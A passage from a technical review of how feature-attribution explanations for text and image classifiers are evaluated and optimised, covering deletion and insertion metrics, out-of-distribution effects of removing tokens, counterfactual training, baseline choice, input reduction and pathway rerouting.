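For any $l$, the top $l$ tokens have a higher total score than any other $l$ tokens, so removing them has the largest effect. The order is therefore optimal for deletion and the similar metrics. For insertion, adding the top tokens to an empty input must also give the same text as removing all the others from the full input. A metric that measures how much of the output remains must fall whenever $\Delta$ rises.

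The logic is sound, but the assumption is very demanding. A text of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, and 20 numbers would have to rank the effects of all of them correctly.

Zhou and Shah's beam search indirectly tests this condition. If the condition held, the best choice at each step would always be the token with the next highest score, so a beam of width 1 would find the best possible ranking, apart from exact ties. On their film reviews, a width of 100 scored slightly higher than a width of 1, so the condition must fail for at least some of those reviews.

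DeepFaith's scores are also far from what a common optimum would give. If the metric correlates ranks, scores that meet the condition should have a correlation of 1, apart from ties. The trained explainer's correlation was 0.162 for a transformer that classifies IMDb film reviews, 0.026 for an image classifier, and 0.788 for a simple model that predicts age from a table of health data. The low values could mean that no common optimum exists or that training failed to find it, and the scores alone don't show which.

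Training seems to have been difficult. Guo and colleagues first take attributions from existing methods and filter out those that score badly on any of the ten metrics. They train the explainer to imitate the rest, then gradually switch to maximising the correlation in the theorem. The table shows what each part of this training contributes for the IMDb transformer.

| Training | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
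|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then correlation | 0.189 | 0.806 | 0.162 |
| Imitation only | 0.192 | 0.784 | 0.058 |
| Correlation only | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.023 |

Training DeepFaith's explainer only to imitate older attributions was enough to reach nearly the full deletion score. Training it only on the theoretical objective gave the worst result, even on correlation, which that objective was meant to maximise. The explainer is therefore better understood as a refined combination of older attributions than as an approximation to ground truth.

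### Speed and quality

Trained explainers are much faster. On a transformer that sorts news articles by topic, DeepFaith took 0.4 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 26 for occlusion and 112 for LIME. The evidence on quality is weaker. DeepFaith's average rank over the ten metrics was 2.7 on that task, the same as occlusion's. On the IMDb transformer it did better, with 2.1 against occlusion's 3.6. But Guo and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per explanation, far fewer than those methods need on a long text, and they didn't compare DeepFaith with any search that optimises a metric for each input.

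*Learn to Rank* does include one, on an image classifier. Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), a 2025 method, searches for the best order of image patches separately for each picture. TIS scores patches by running the classifier on subsets of them.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
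| Trained explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| Trained explainer, refined for three steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.55 |

The trained explainer matches MDA on insertion, beats it on deletion, and runs about 850 times as fast. Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that the time saved makes up for this after roughly 1,200 explanations compared with MDA and 14,000 compared with TIS. They use elapsed time, and counting the four cards separately would roughly quadruple both numbers. A company that explains every decision would still reach them easily, but someone investigating a handful of prompts would not.

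The explainer's quick prediction can beat MDA's search on the search's own objective, partly because MDA ranks fixed patches, while the explainer scores individual pixels and can follow the outline of an object. The explainer would not have this advantage on text, where both methods would rank tokens. In early experiments on text, Hase and colleagues found that a trained explainer did far worse than the other methods that score tokens, and they left it out of their comparison. They suggest that it is hard to learn a rule that finds good explanations for every input.

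The refined version in the last row combines the two approaches by starting from the explainer's prediction and then taking three gradient steps on the same soft scores for the given image. It had the best deletion and insertion scores and was still about 25 times as fast as MDA.

A trained explainer may also depend less on the model than one would expect from its scores. Schinagl and colleagues applied an explainer trained for one classifier to a related one. The difference between its insertion and deletion scores was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained for the second classifier and 0.624 for MDA, which searches on that classifier directly. The researchers suggest that classifiers that are right about an image tend to rely on similar evidence. If so, an explainer can score well by learning which parts of an image usually matter, and may miss what is unusual about a particular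 model.

Another of their experiments shows this. They fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and the classifier reached 100% accuracy on sunglasses with the circle. The explainer, which they had trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Its attributions moved to the circle only over the next few refinement steps, using gradients from the fine-tuned classifier.

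## What happens when tokens are removed from the input

Every objective described so far requires running the model on text with words missing. For "slow but utterly charming", the classifier may have to score "charming" alone, or "slow but utterly". Few reviews in the training data look like either fragment, so both are out-of-distribution inputs, and a model's response to them can be erratic. Erratic responses are a bigger problem for a search than for a fixed rule, because a search tries many fragments and keeps the one with the most extreme response.

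### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues raised the same objection as Sundararajan and colleagues, that a fall in confidence may come from strange text as well as from lost information. Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained model. They argue that if the prediction changes when tokens are replaced, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. Training on such fragments might have changed the output, but it would also have produced a different model.

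Their own argument is about what people take an explanation to mean:

1. When people hear that a word was "important", they expect this to reflect how the model learned from its training data to treat that word as evidence.
2. On out-of-distribution inputs, the training data do little to determine the output. It depends much more on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on design choices such as the strength of regularisation.
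3. An attribution computed from those outputs therefore partly reflects the seed and the design choices, so it tells people something other than what they expect.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. The same argument applies to a metric computed on fragments, no matter which method produced the attribution.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single dictionary words. To explain any prediction, the researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token and compares the two outputs, but a lone mask token never appeared in the training data. Suppose two such classifiers, trained with different seeds, both give "charming" a confidence of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The importance of "charming" is 0.45 for the first and 0.05 for the second, although both learned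 the same thing about the word.

The first premise is a claim about people. Hase and colleagues don't support it with a user study, but it seems right for anyone who wants to know why a model labelled a complete review as it did. The second premise is a matter of degree, since the seed also affects a model's output on ordinary text.

Hase and colleagues agree that a trained model's behaviour on a fragment is still its behaviour. Someone who wants to know how a deployed classifier handles damaged or truncated text should therefore test it on such text, even if the random seed influenced its behaviour. But most readers of an attribution aren't asking about damaged text.

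### Five ways to remove a token

If fragments are the problem, some replacement functions may produce more familiar inputs than others. Hase and colleagues compared the five described earlier: blocking attention, inserting mask tokens, deleting tokens, zeroing embeddings, and averaging over substitutes that a language model proposes.

The researchers trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Accuracy falls partly because information is lost, but that loss is the same for every function that removes the same tokens. Differences in accuracy between functions therefore indicate how unfamiliar the resulting inputs are to the classifiers.

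The two best ways to remove tokens were blocking attention and substituting the mask token. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Deletion, which Zhou and Shah use, was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on SST-2.

Averaging over likely substitutes was often more than 10 points behind the best function, which is surprising because it is the only one that gives the model complete sentences. Part of the gap may come from the test, because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random masks per input for the other functions but used only one for averaging because it was so slow. The substitutes can also introduce new evidence. A language model that fills the gap in "a ___ film" has to insert an adjective,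 and most adjectives suggest a label.

### Training on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues' preferred remedy is to add fragments to the training data, which they call *counterfactual training*. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and the original label. Over many examples, the model learns how often each label goes with the evidence that remains, which is a sensible output for a fragment, even though some copies lose the words that justified their label.

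Retraining this way lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy on texts with tokens removed improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement functions almost disappeared.

The random fragments differ from the ones a search would choose. Training on real explanations would reduce this mismatch, but it could take up to a thousand times as many model runs, and the best explanations change whenever the weights do. Hase and colleagues tried this on a small scale and found that the resulting models were sometimes less robust than those trained on random fragments.

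They then repeated their searches on the retrained models. The table shows the best sets that parallel local search found, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, standard model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, retrained model | Comprehensiveness, standard model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| SST-2 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
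| BoolQ | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| FEVER | −2.0 | −3.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | −10.2 | −9.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.8 | −20.3 | 56.3 | 38.7 |

On SNLI, the standard models' scores implied that a few words produced even more confidence than the full text. For the retrained models, confidence on the best words the search could find was 14 points lower than on the full text. The second result is more believable, because judging whether one sentence follows from another usually requires most of both sentences. Hase and colleagues conclude that both metrics are easier to optimise when the fragments are unfamiliar to the model, because it is easier to find one that pushes the confidence close to 0 or 1. The standard models' scores therefore partly reflected how erratic those models were.

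However, the effect is uneven. Comprehensiveness got worse on all six datasets, while sufficiency got much worse only on SNLI and improved slightly on two others. The retrained classifiers are also different models, so some of the change could come from their relying on more of the text, but the scores can't isolate that part.

The advantage of searching also shrank with retraining. On BoolQ, parallel local search beat LIME on comprehensiveness by 20.8 points for the standard models and by 11.6 for the retrained ones. On SNLI, its lead in sufficiency fell from 21.7 points to 12.9. It still leads in most comparisons, so searching finds better sets. But a good part of its original lead seems to have come from exploiting the models' odd responses to incomplete inputs.

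The worse scores might make retrained models look harder to explain. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring standard models for that reason, since they are "more easily explained" only because of behaviour that nobody intended to train.

### Masked language models built for measurement

Zhou and Shah proposed optimising the metric directly but set aside the out-of-distribution problem. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) solves that problem before optimising. Its version of the training leaves half of each batch complete and masks a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text of the other half. The varying share matters because a ranking metric removes tokens until none are left.

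They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. They also checked in two ways whether masked text had become familiar to the model.

One check masks every token, leaving only the length of the text as information. A model should still do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, while models trained with masks reached it.

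The other check is a statistical test that compares the model's internal vectors for a masked test example with those for randomly masked validation examples. It gives a low p-value if they look different. Madsen and colleagues ran the test on text masked in the order given by each attribution, because those masks aren't random. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently. Passing means that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the input is in distribution.

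Masking tokens and measuring performance is a more meaningful test with these models. Madsen and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens in steps, recomputing the attribution after each step. They then measured the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. The table compares Zhou and Shah's beam search with three computed attributions. The bAbI-2 dataset consists of artificial questions about short stories.

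| Attribution (higher is better) | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search performs best, with occlusion close behind. On other datasets occlusion occasionally does better, because a beam of limited width can miss the best order. Recomputing occlusion after each step makes it resemble a greedy search, so it is a stronger baseline here than occlusion computed once.

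These scores also need care because they can exceed what Madsen and colleagues call the theoretical optimum, an attribution that immediately reduces performance to the level of a fully masked text. Beam search reaches 187% of that optimum on SST-2. It can do so by removing the evidence for the correct label and leaving the evidence against it, which makes the model predict the wrong label. Training on masked text makes the model's responses more reliable, but a search can still find tokens whose removal causes wrong predictions.

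### The choice of baseline can decide the winner

Most published comparisons use models without such training, so the replacement function can affect which attribution method ranks highest. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied this effect on image classifiers in *Back to the Baseline*. They tested 11 replacements, which image researchers call baselines, including black pixels, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. When they ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score, the order changed greatly from one baseline to the next. Researchers could therefore choose a baseline that favours their own method.

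The instability doesn't require a complicated model. Take a linear model

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Setting feature $i$ to zero in a linear model changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best order for deletion depends on both the weights and the values. Adding random noise $\xi$ to the feature changes the output by $w_i\xi$, so only the weights matter. For example, feature A might have a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and feature B a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, which makes B more important. Noise averaging 0.5 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5, which makes A more important. Picard and colleagues prove that occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input are optimal for deletion with the zero baseline, and that the plain gradient is optimal with noise. These results don't depend on the features being pixels.

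By the same theory, insertion should be just as unstable, yet its rankings hardly changed in Picard and colleagues' experiments. They found that this is because insertion starts with an image made entirely of baseline and accumulates 80% of its score while the image is still far out of distribution. The score therefore mostly measures how quickly a method gets the model out of that state. Deletion accumulates most of its score early, while the image is nearly intact.

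The text results don't support a general rule of trusting comprehensiveness over sufficiency, which corresponds to insertion. Retraining changed Hase and colleagues' comprehensiveness scores on more datasets than their sufficiency scores. Optimising for comprehensiveness can favour the few deletions that disrupt the model's output most, even when the rest of the text is intact.

A good baseline should remove information without making the input strange. Picard and colleagues found that standard baselines trade one goal against the other. Realistic replacements have the same problem because they can restore the removed information. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator used to fill in the missing background will add more snow. A language model that fills the gap in "a ___ and superb film" could likewise insert a synonym of the missing word.

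One proposed solution is an image, computed separately for each classifier, that makes the activations in the classifier's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible. It offers a better balance than the standard baselines, but computing it requires access to the model's internals.

### Models that generate text

Most of the text results so far come from BERT and RoBERTa, which were originally trained to fill in masked words. Chatbots and other generative models are trained to predict the next token, so the usual mask token has no learned meaning for them. The best replacement function for BERT can therefore be one of the worst for a generative model.

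Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured this on Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They counted an altered film review as out of distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original reviews. The table shows the percentage of altered reviews that were out of distribution when the tokens to replace were selected using occlusion. It covers two versions of the model, one trained further on the task and one trained to follow instructions in general.

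| What happens to the chosen tokens | Fine-tuned for the task | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| Attention blocked | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 1.8 | 97.3 |
| Rewritten by another language model | 1.3 | 1.6 |

For the general version, deleting tokens was the least bad of the simple options, but the result depends on which tokens are deleted. When Kernel SHAP chose them, 81.4% of the shortened reviews were out of distribution. The low figures for the fine-tuned version are encouraging but limited, because the test measures how surprising the text is, not whether the prediction on it makes sense.

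Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, also found little difference between replacement functions on fine-tuned models. Sufficiency scores were similar whether they removed the surrounding text or masked it, for two models trained to fill in masks and two small generative ones. But average sufficiency on the same human-marked passages was positive for BERT and negative for the newer ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the two models may handle missing context differently, which would make their sufficiency scores hard to compare.

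Larger generative models show bigger disagreements. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models on four tasks with two replacement functions, one that deletes tokens and one that replaces them with tokens from unrelated examples. For each attribution, they kept the top 20% of tokens and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random selections that the attribution beats.

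On inference questions like those in SNLI, attention weights from Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same explanation looked either very good or worse than chance. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two rates were almost equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Across 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement moved five across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts and replacement on long reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review.

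Comparing against random selections matters as much as the second function. With deletion, about a third of the attributions did worse than random tokens, which is not visible in a raw score. In a further test on written-out reasoning, a Llama model's win rate on film reviews was only 20% despite a high comprehensiveness score of 0.86, because removing almost anything damaged the output.

### Keeping the same amount of text

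Comparisons can also be misleading if one method's test input contains more tokens than another's. This doesn't happen when the number of tokens kept is fixed, but it can with metrics that use the sizes of the scores. A pair of metrics by Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, and otherwise sets it to zero. An attribution with high scores everywhere therefore keeps most of the text.

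In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured the effect of removing tokens from long film reviews given to a Llama model.

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method | 20 | 0.087 |
| Value Zeroing, which zeroes internal vectors | 8 | 0.032 |

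Random scores beat both real attribution methods because they kept far more of the review. This flaw would make soft sufficiency useless as an optimisation target, since a search could get a perfect result by raising every score towards 1, which leaves the text unchanged.

Huang and Chan fix the expected share of words kept at a chosen value $\pi$. They raise every score to a power $\alpha$, which preserves the ranking, and choose $\alpha$ so that

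$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. Taking their square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6. Huang and Chan compute the metrics for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

With this control, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both models tested, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But on soft comprehensiveness, random scores beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model. In the curves for short film reviews, the real methods had an advantage only when they kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words incorrectly. The control also doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, because a sentence with half its embeddings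 set to zero is still an unnatural input.

### When the model can't be retrained

Counterfactual training is the most thorough remedy, but few people can retrain a large model, and users of a commercial model often can't even see its probabilities. The alternatives depend on how much access they have to the model.

Someone with a model's weights can fine-tune a copy on altered inputs and run the removal test on that copy. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) trains the copy on randomly masked inputs and never removes a larger share of an input during the test than it did in training. Zheng and colleagues designed it to improve on an older approach, which retrains a model for every attribution method on inputs missing the features that method chose. That retraining takes a lot of compute, and the pattern of missing features can itself reveal the label. To check their test, they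 added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method, so they knew in advance how the noisy versions should rank, and the test recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics. Basu and Chakraborty point out that testing a fine-tuned copy shows whether the explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, while an auditor wants to know whether it is faithful to the model as deployed.

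If only the model's output scores for each label are available, a correction to those scores may help. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, start from the observation that missing features often push a model towards one particular label. A classifier of brain scans, for instance, switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Their method takes the vector of output scores $z$ and replaces it with

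$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on inputs with missing features match the model's original predictions as closely as possible. For four labels, this requires fitting 20 numbers, and the fitting problem has no false optima. They recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features. In tests that included Llama-3.1 8B on medical exam questions, the method reduced the bias and was competitive with retraining. They also report better sufficiency for LIME and SHAP on brain scans. The benefit is probably smaller for a search. One linear correction can remove a general bias towards a label, but it can't fix the odd responses to particular fragments that a search tends to find.

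Replacing the removed tokens with fluent text requires no change to the explained model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh train a second language model to fill the gaps so that the text supports a different label. They start by removing the top 10% of tokens and remove more until the prediction changes or half the text has been removed. An attribution is better if fewer tokens have to be replaced to change the prediction. On film reviews with the fine-tuned Gemma, this took about 33% of the tokens on average with the simple gradient method and about 45% with integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, which did no better than random choice. The result also depends on how well the second model rewrites text, but the ranking of the methods was similar with three rewriting models.

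The easiest option is to use several replacement functions and compare each result with random selections. For an optimised attribution, this comparison reveals little when it uses the same function as the search, because the search has already rejected hundreds of worse selections. Searching with one function and testing with another is more informative. If the two scores differ widely, the score depends more on how the words were removed than on which words they were.

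For chatbots, the response to the altered prompt also needs checking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour such as a refusal, which an erasure metric would record as a large effect of the missing words. The opposite error can occur when the model learned the relevant fact in training. It may then give the same answer with the passage masked, and the metric would count the passage as unimportant.

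## How a high score can mislead

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, has exceptions. A metric makes a good target if the only practical way to raise it is to improve what it is supposed to measure. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) points out that lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took real advances in computer vision.

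There are at least three other ways to raise an attribution's score. The search can find an input that produces the model's output through a different computation from the one the original input triggered. Someone can alter the model so that its responses to fragments of the input score highly. Or a trained explainer can encode the answer in its choice of tokens.

### Fragments that keep the prediction

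*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model may need very little of a text to make the same prediction. Its procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence and stops before the prediction changes. It uses a gradient to estimate how much each word matters and a beam search of width five to look for the shortest remainder. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on.

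One of their models was given a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments", with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction kept the whole passage but cut the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. As an explanation, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of zero.

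Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on three tasks: SQuAD (questions about a passage), SNLI (a sentence-pair task), and VQA (questions about a picture). On average, 2.3 words remained of the SQuAD and VQA questions, and 1.5 words remained for SNLI. They then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had got right. People's answers differed between the full and reduced versions, although the model's stayed the same.

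| Task | People's accuracy, full text (%) | People's accuracy, reduced text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, sentence contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

When people had to choose between a reduced text and one shortened at random to the same length, they picked the reduced text between 42% and 62% of the time, so the reduced texts looked almost random to them.

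Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident answers on complete texts but never teaches it to be unsure about nonsense. In one of their examples, a passage names the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The gradient ranks "Broncos" as the least important word, so it is removed first. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence stays at about 0.9 until only a few words remain.

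They call this a failure of the model, not of the explanation, and that seems right for "Broncos". A low score for "Broncos" accurately reflects how little the model uses the word, which would be worth knowing. But presenting "did" as the word that mattered is misleading, because almost any other input would also be enough to keep the answer.

Some nonsensical remainders may carry real information. When Feng and colleagues fed 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which suggests that both models had picked up the same patterns from the data. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues found that classifiers trained on small photographs stayed confident with 95% of the picture masked, when people could no longer make out anything meaningful.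 But pixels from the borders of ImageNet photographs were enough to train and test a classifier. If a border predicts the label, the flaw is in the dataset, and an explanation that highlights the border is correct.

The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose is to train the model to be unsure about reduced inputs. They fine-tuned each model to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}}H\bigl(f(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

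where the $\tilde{x}$ are reduced inputs and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over the labels. Accuracy on complete texts barely changed. The average SQuAD remainder grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's accuracy on it rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts instead brought no such improvement. This partly conflicts with Hase and colleagues' preference for random fragments, though they kept the original labels and judged the result by accuracy on fragments. Models may need training on the specific fragments a search finds before they stop being overconfident on them.

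Large language models also tolerate heavy cuts to their prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) applies greedy pruning to natural prompts averaging 39 tokens and reports that 61% of the tokens can be removed without changing the model's continuation. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens prompts that contain worked examples, and removes 65.3% of the characters on average while keeping the content of the output the same. The average was 85.8% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 51.7% for one with 8 billion. These results are weaker evidence of a fault than "did" is, because a long prompt can be wordy or repetitive. A shortened prompt is suspicious when a person couldn't have produced the answer from the words that remain.

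### Raising the insertion score by another route

Input reduction shows that a fragment of the input can keep the output, but not whether the model reaches that output in the same way as before. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, looked inside image classifiers to find out. They distinguish output faithfulness (whether the highlighted pixels control the prediction) from internal faithfulness (whether they do so through the computation that produced the original prediction). They call output faithfulness without internal faithfulness *pathway rerouting*.

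To provoke it, they built a method that maximises the insertion score and nothing else, called Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO). It learns five soft masks for each picture, which replace 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the image with a plain background colour. For a share $q$ of the $N$ pixels, the mask $m_q$ minimises

$$-f\bigl(\hat{x}(m_q)\bigr)+\beta\,\Bigl|\sum_i m_{q,i}-(1-q)N\Bigr|$$

Here $\hat{x}(m_q)$ is the mixture of picture and background, and $f$ is the classifier's raw score for its original label, before conversion to a probability. The penalty keeps the mask at its intended size. EQO starts with the smallest kept area and takes 100 gradient steps per mask. Each later mask can only add to the one before, so the five masks are nested. The attribution is their average. A pixel fully kept in all five masks scores 1, and a pixel that appears only in the largest mask scores at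 most 0.2.

EQO had the highest insertion score in every comparison. Zhang and McMillan then tested whether the score depended on the features behind the original prediction:

1. Run the classifier on the intact picture and look at the channels in its last feature block. A channel detects one feature across the whole image, and the ResNet50 classifier has 2,048 of them there.
2. Disable the channel whose loss lowers the confidence most. Repeat until the confidence has fallen to half its original value.
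3. Keep those channels disabled and run the whole insertion test again.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

$\rho$ is the share of the score that remains. If the highlighted pixels work through the original features, $\rho$ should be low. The table gives results for ResNet50 on 3,000 ImageNet pictures. The second and third rows use ClipGrad, Zhang and McMillan's remedy.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score surviving |
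|---|---|---|---|
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% |
| EQO with stricter ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.516 | 0.149 | 41% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 34% |

With the original features disabled, most other methods kept between 38% and 46% of their scores, and two gradient methods with low insertion scores kept slightly less. Unconstrained EQO kept 82%, which left it with a score of roughly 0.70, higher than any other method scored with the features intact.

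Disabling the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16, another classifier, left about 99.5% of the average score, so the gap is not a side effect of damaging the network. EQO also stood out in all nine combinations of layer and stopping point that Zhang and McMillan tried on VGG16, so the gap does not depend on one choice of either. A high $\rho$ shows that other channels are enough to produce the score, but the original ones may still have contributed while they were active.

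Extremal perturbations, the method of Fong and colleagues, also searches for a mask that maximises the output, yet only 41% of its score survives. Searching is therefore not enough to cause rerouting. Their method allows only smooth masks, while EQO can set every pixel separately. On VGG16, EQO's maps were scattered specks. The largest connected patch held only 2.4% of the top fifth of pixels, compared with 75.7% for the stricter ClipGrad version.

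In the most striking test, Zhang and McMillan gave EQO a completely black picture and used it to try to make the classifier predict each of the 999 ImageNet classes other than the one it already assigned to black. EQO succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of the classes, depending on the classifier, even though a black picture contains no evidence for any of them. The background that EQO mixes in isn't black, so a soft mask can create a pattern in the shades between the two, and the classifier responds to that pattern.

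A second output metric, deletion, would have given some warning on ResNet50, where EQO had the worst score of any method, 0.207 against 0.149 for the next worst. This qualifies Zhang and McMillan's statement that metrics computed from the output alone cannot detect rerouting. But the warning isn't reliable, because on a vision transformer EQO's deletion score of 0.184 was well within the range of the other methods.

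### Keeping the search on the original route

ClipGrad changes the gradient that guides the search. Let $a$ be the activation of a unit on the original picture and $\tilde{a}$ its activation on the masked one. On the backward pass, the stricter version replaces the unit's gradient $\gamma$ with

$$\tilde{\gamma}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if following } \gamma \text{ would move } \tilde{a} \text{ further from } a\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

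For example, if a unit's activation was 2 on the original picture and is 3 on the masked one, the search may lower it but gets no signal to raise it further. The looser version blocks increases only in units that were inactive on the original picture. Neither version changes the classifier or its activations on the forward pass.

ClipGrad lowers EQO's insertion score on ResNet50 by about a quarter, but the score is still higher than the 0.566 of the best method outside the EQO family. Producing a map with the stricter version takes 1.6 seconds, compared with 6.3 for RISE and 33.5 for extremal perturbations. ClipGrad also reduces success on the all-black test from nearly every class to at most 0.1%. Some of that improvement follows from ClipGrad's design, because the activations it protects on a black canvas are those of the canvas.

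An attribution can, however, pass one of these tests and fail the other. Another variant blocks only decreases below the original activation. On VGG16, it kept 42% of its score with the channels disabled, which looks normal, but it produced the requested class from a black picture 95.2% of the time.

Zhang and McMillan note that masking changes a network's internal state under any method, and they give no value of $\rho$ at which an explanation becomes wrong, so their test can rank methods but can't show that any of them is correct. The test also depends on choosing channels greedily at one layer and setting them to zero, which may itself put the network in an unnatural state. When they replaced the channels with average values instead, the ratio sometimes exceeded one. All the experiments use single-label image classifiers and simple backgrounds, and more realistic replacements might leave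 less room for rerouting.

The vision transformer result matters most for text, because language models are transformers too. A transformer has no channels of the kind this test disables, so Zhang and McMillan masked the image patches that best supported the original prediction. Unconstrained EQO kept 45.3% of its score and the stricter ClipGrad version kept 39.7%. But two ordinary attribution methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, kept 46.7% and 46.2%, so this version of the test couldn't distinguish EQO from them, possibly because masking a patch removes only part of the picture, while disabling a channel removes a feature wherever it occurs. The evidence of rerouting in the transformer comes mainly from the all-black test, in which EQO produced the requested class 99.5% of the time, and from larger changes in the attention layers.

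Optimising the insertion score can also work better than it did for unconstrained EQO. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained an explainer for image classifiers on that objective. Each training step draws a random number $k$, adds noise to the explainer's scores, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and rewards the explainer if those pixels preserve the classifier's output. They report better faithfulness than earlier methods and good results on other measures, including stability under small changes to the image. The attributions also change when the classifier's weights change, as they should.

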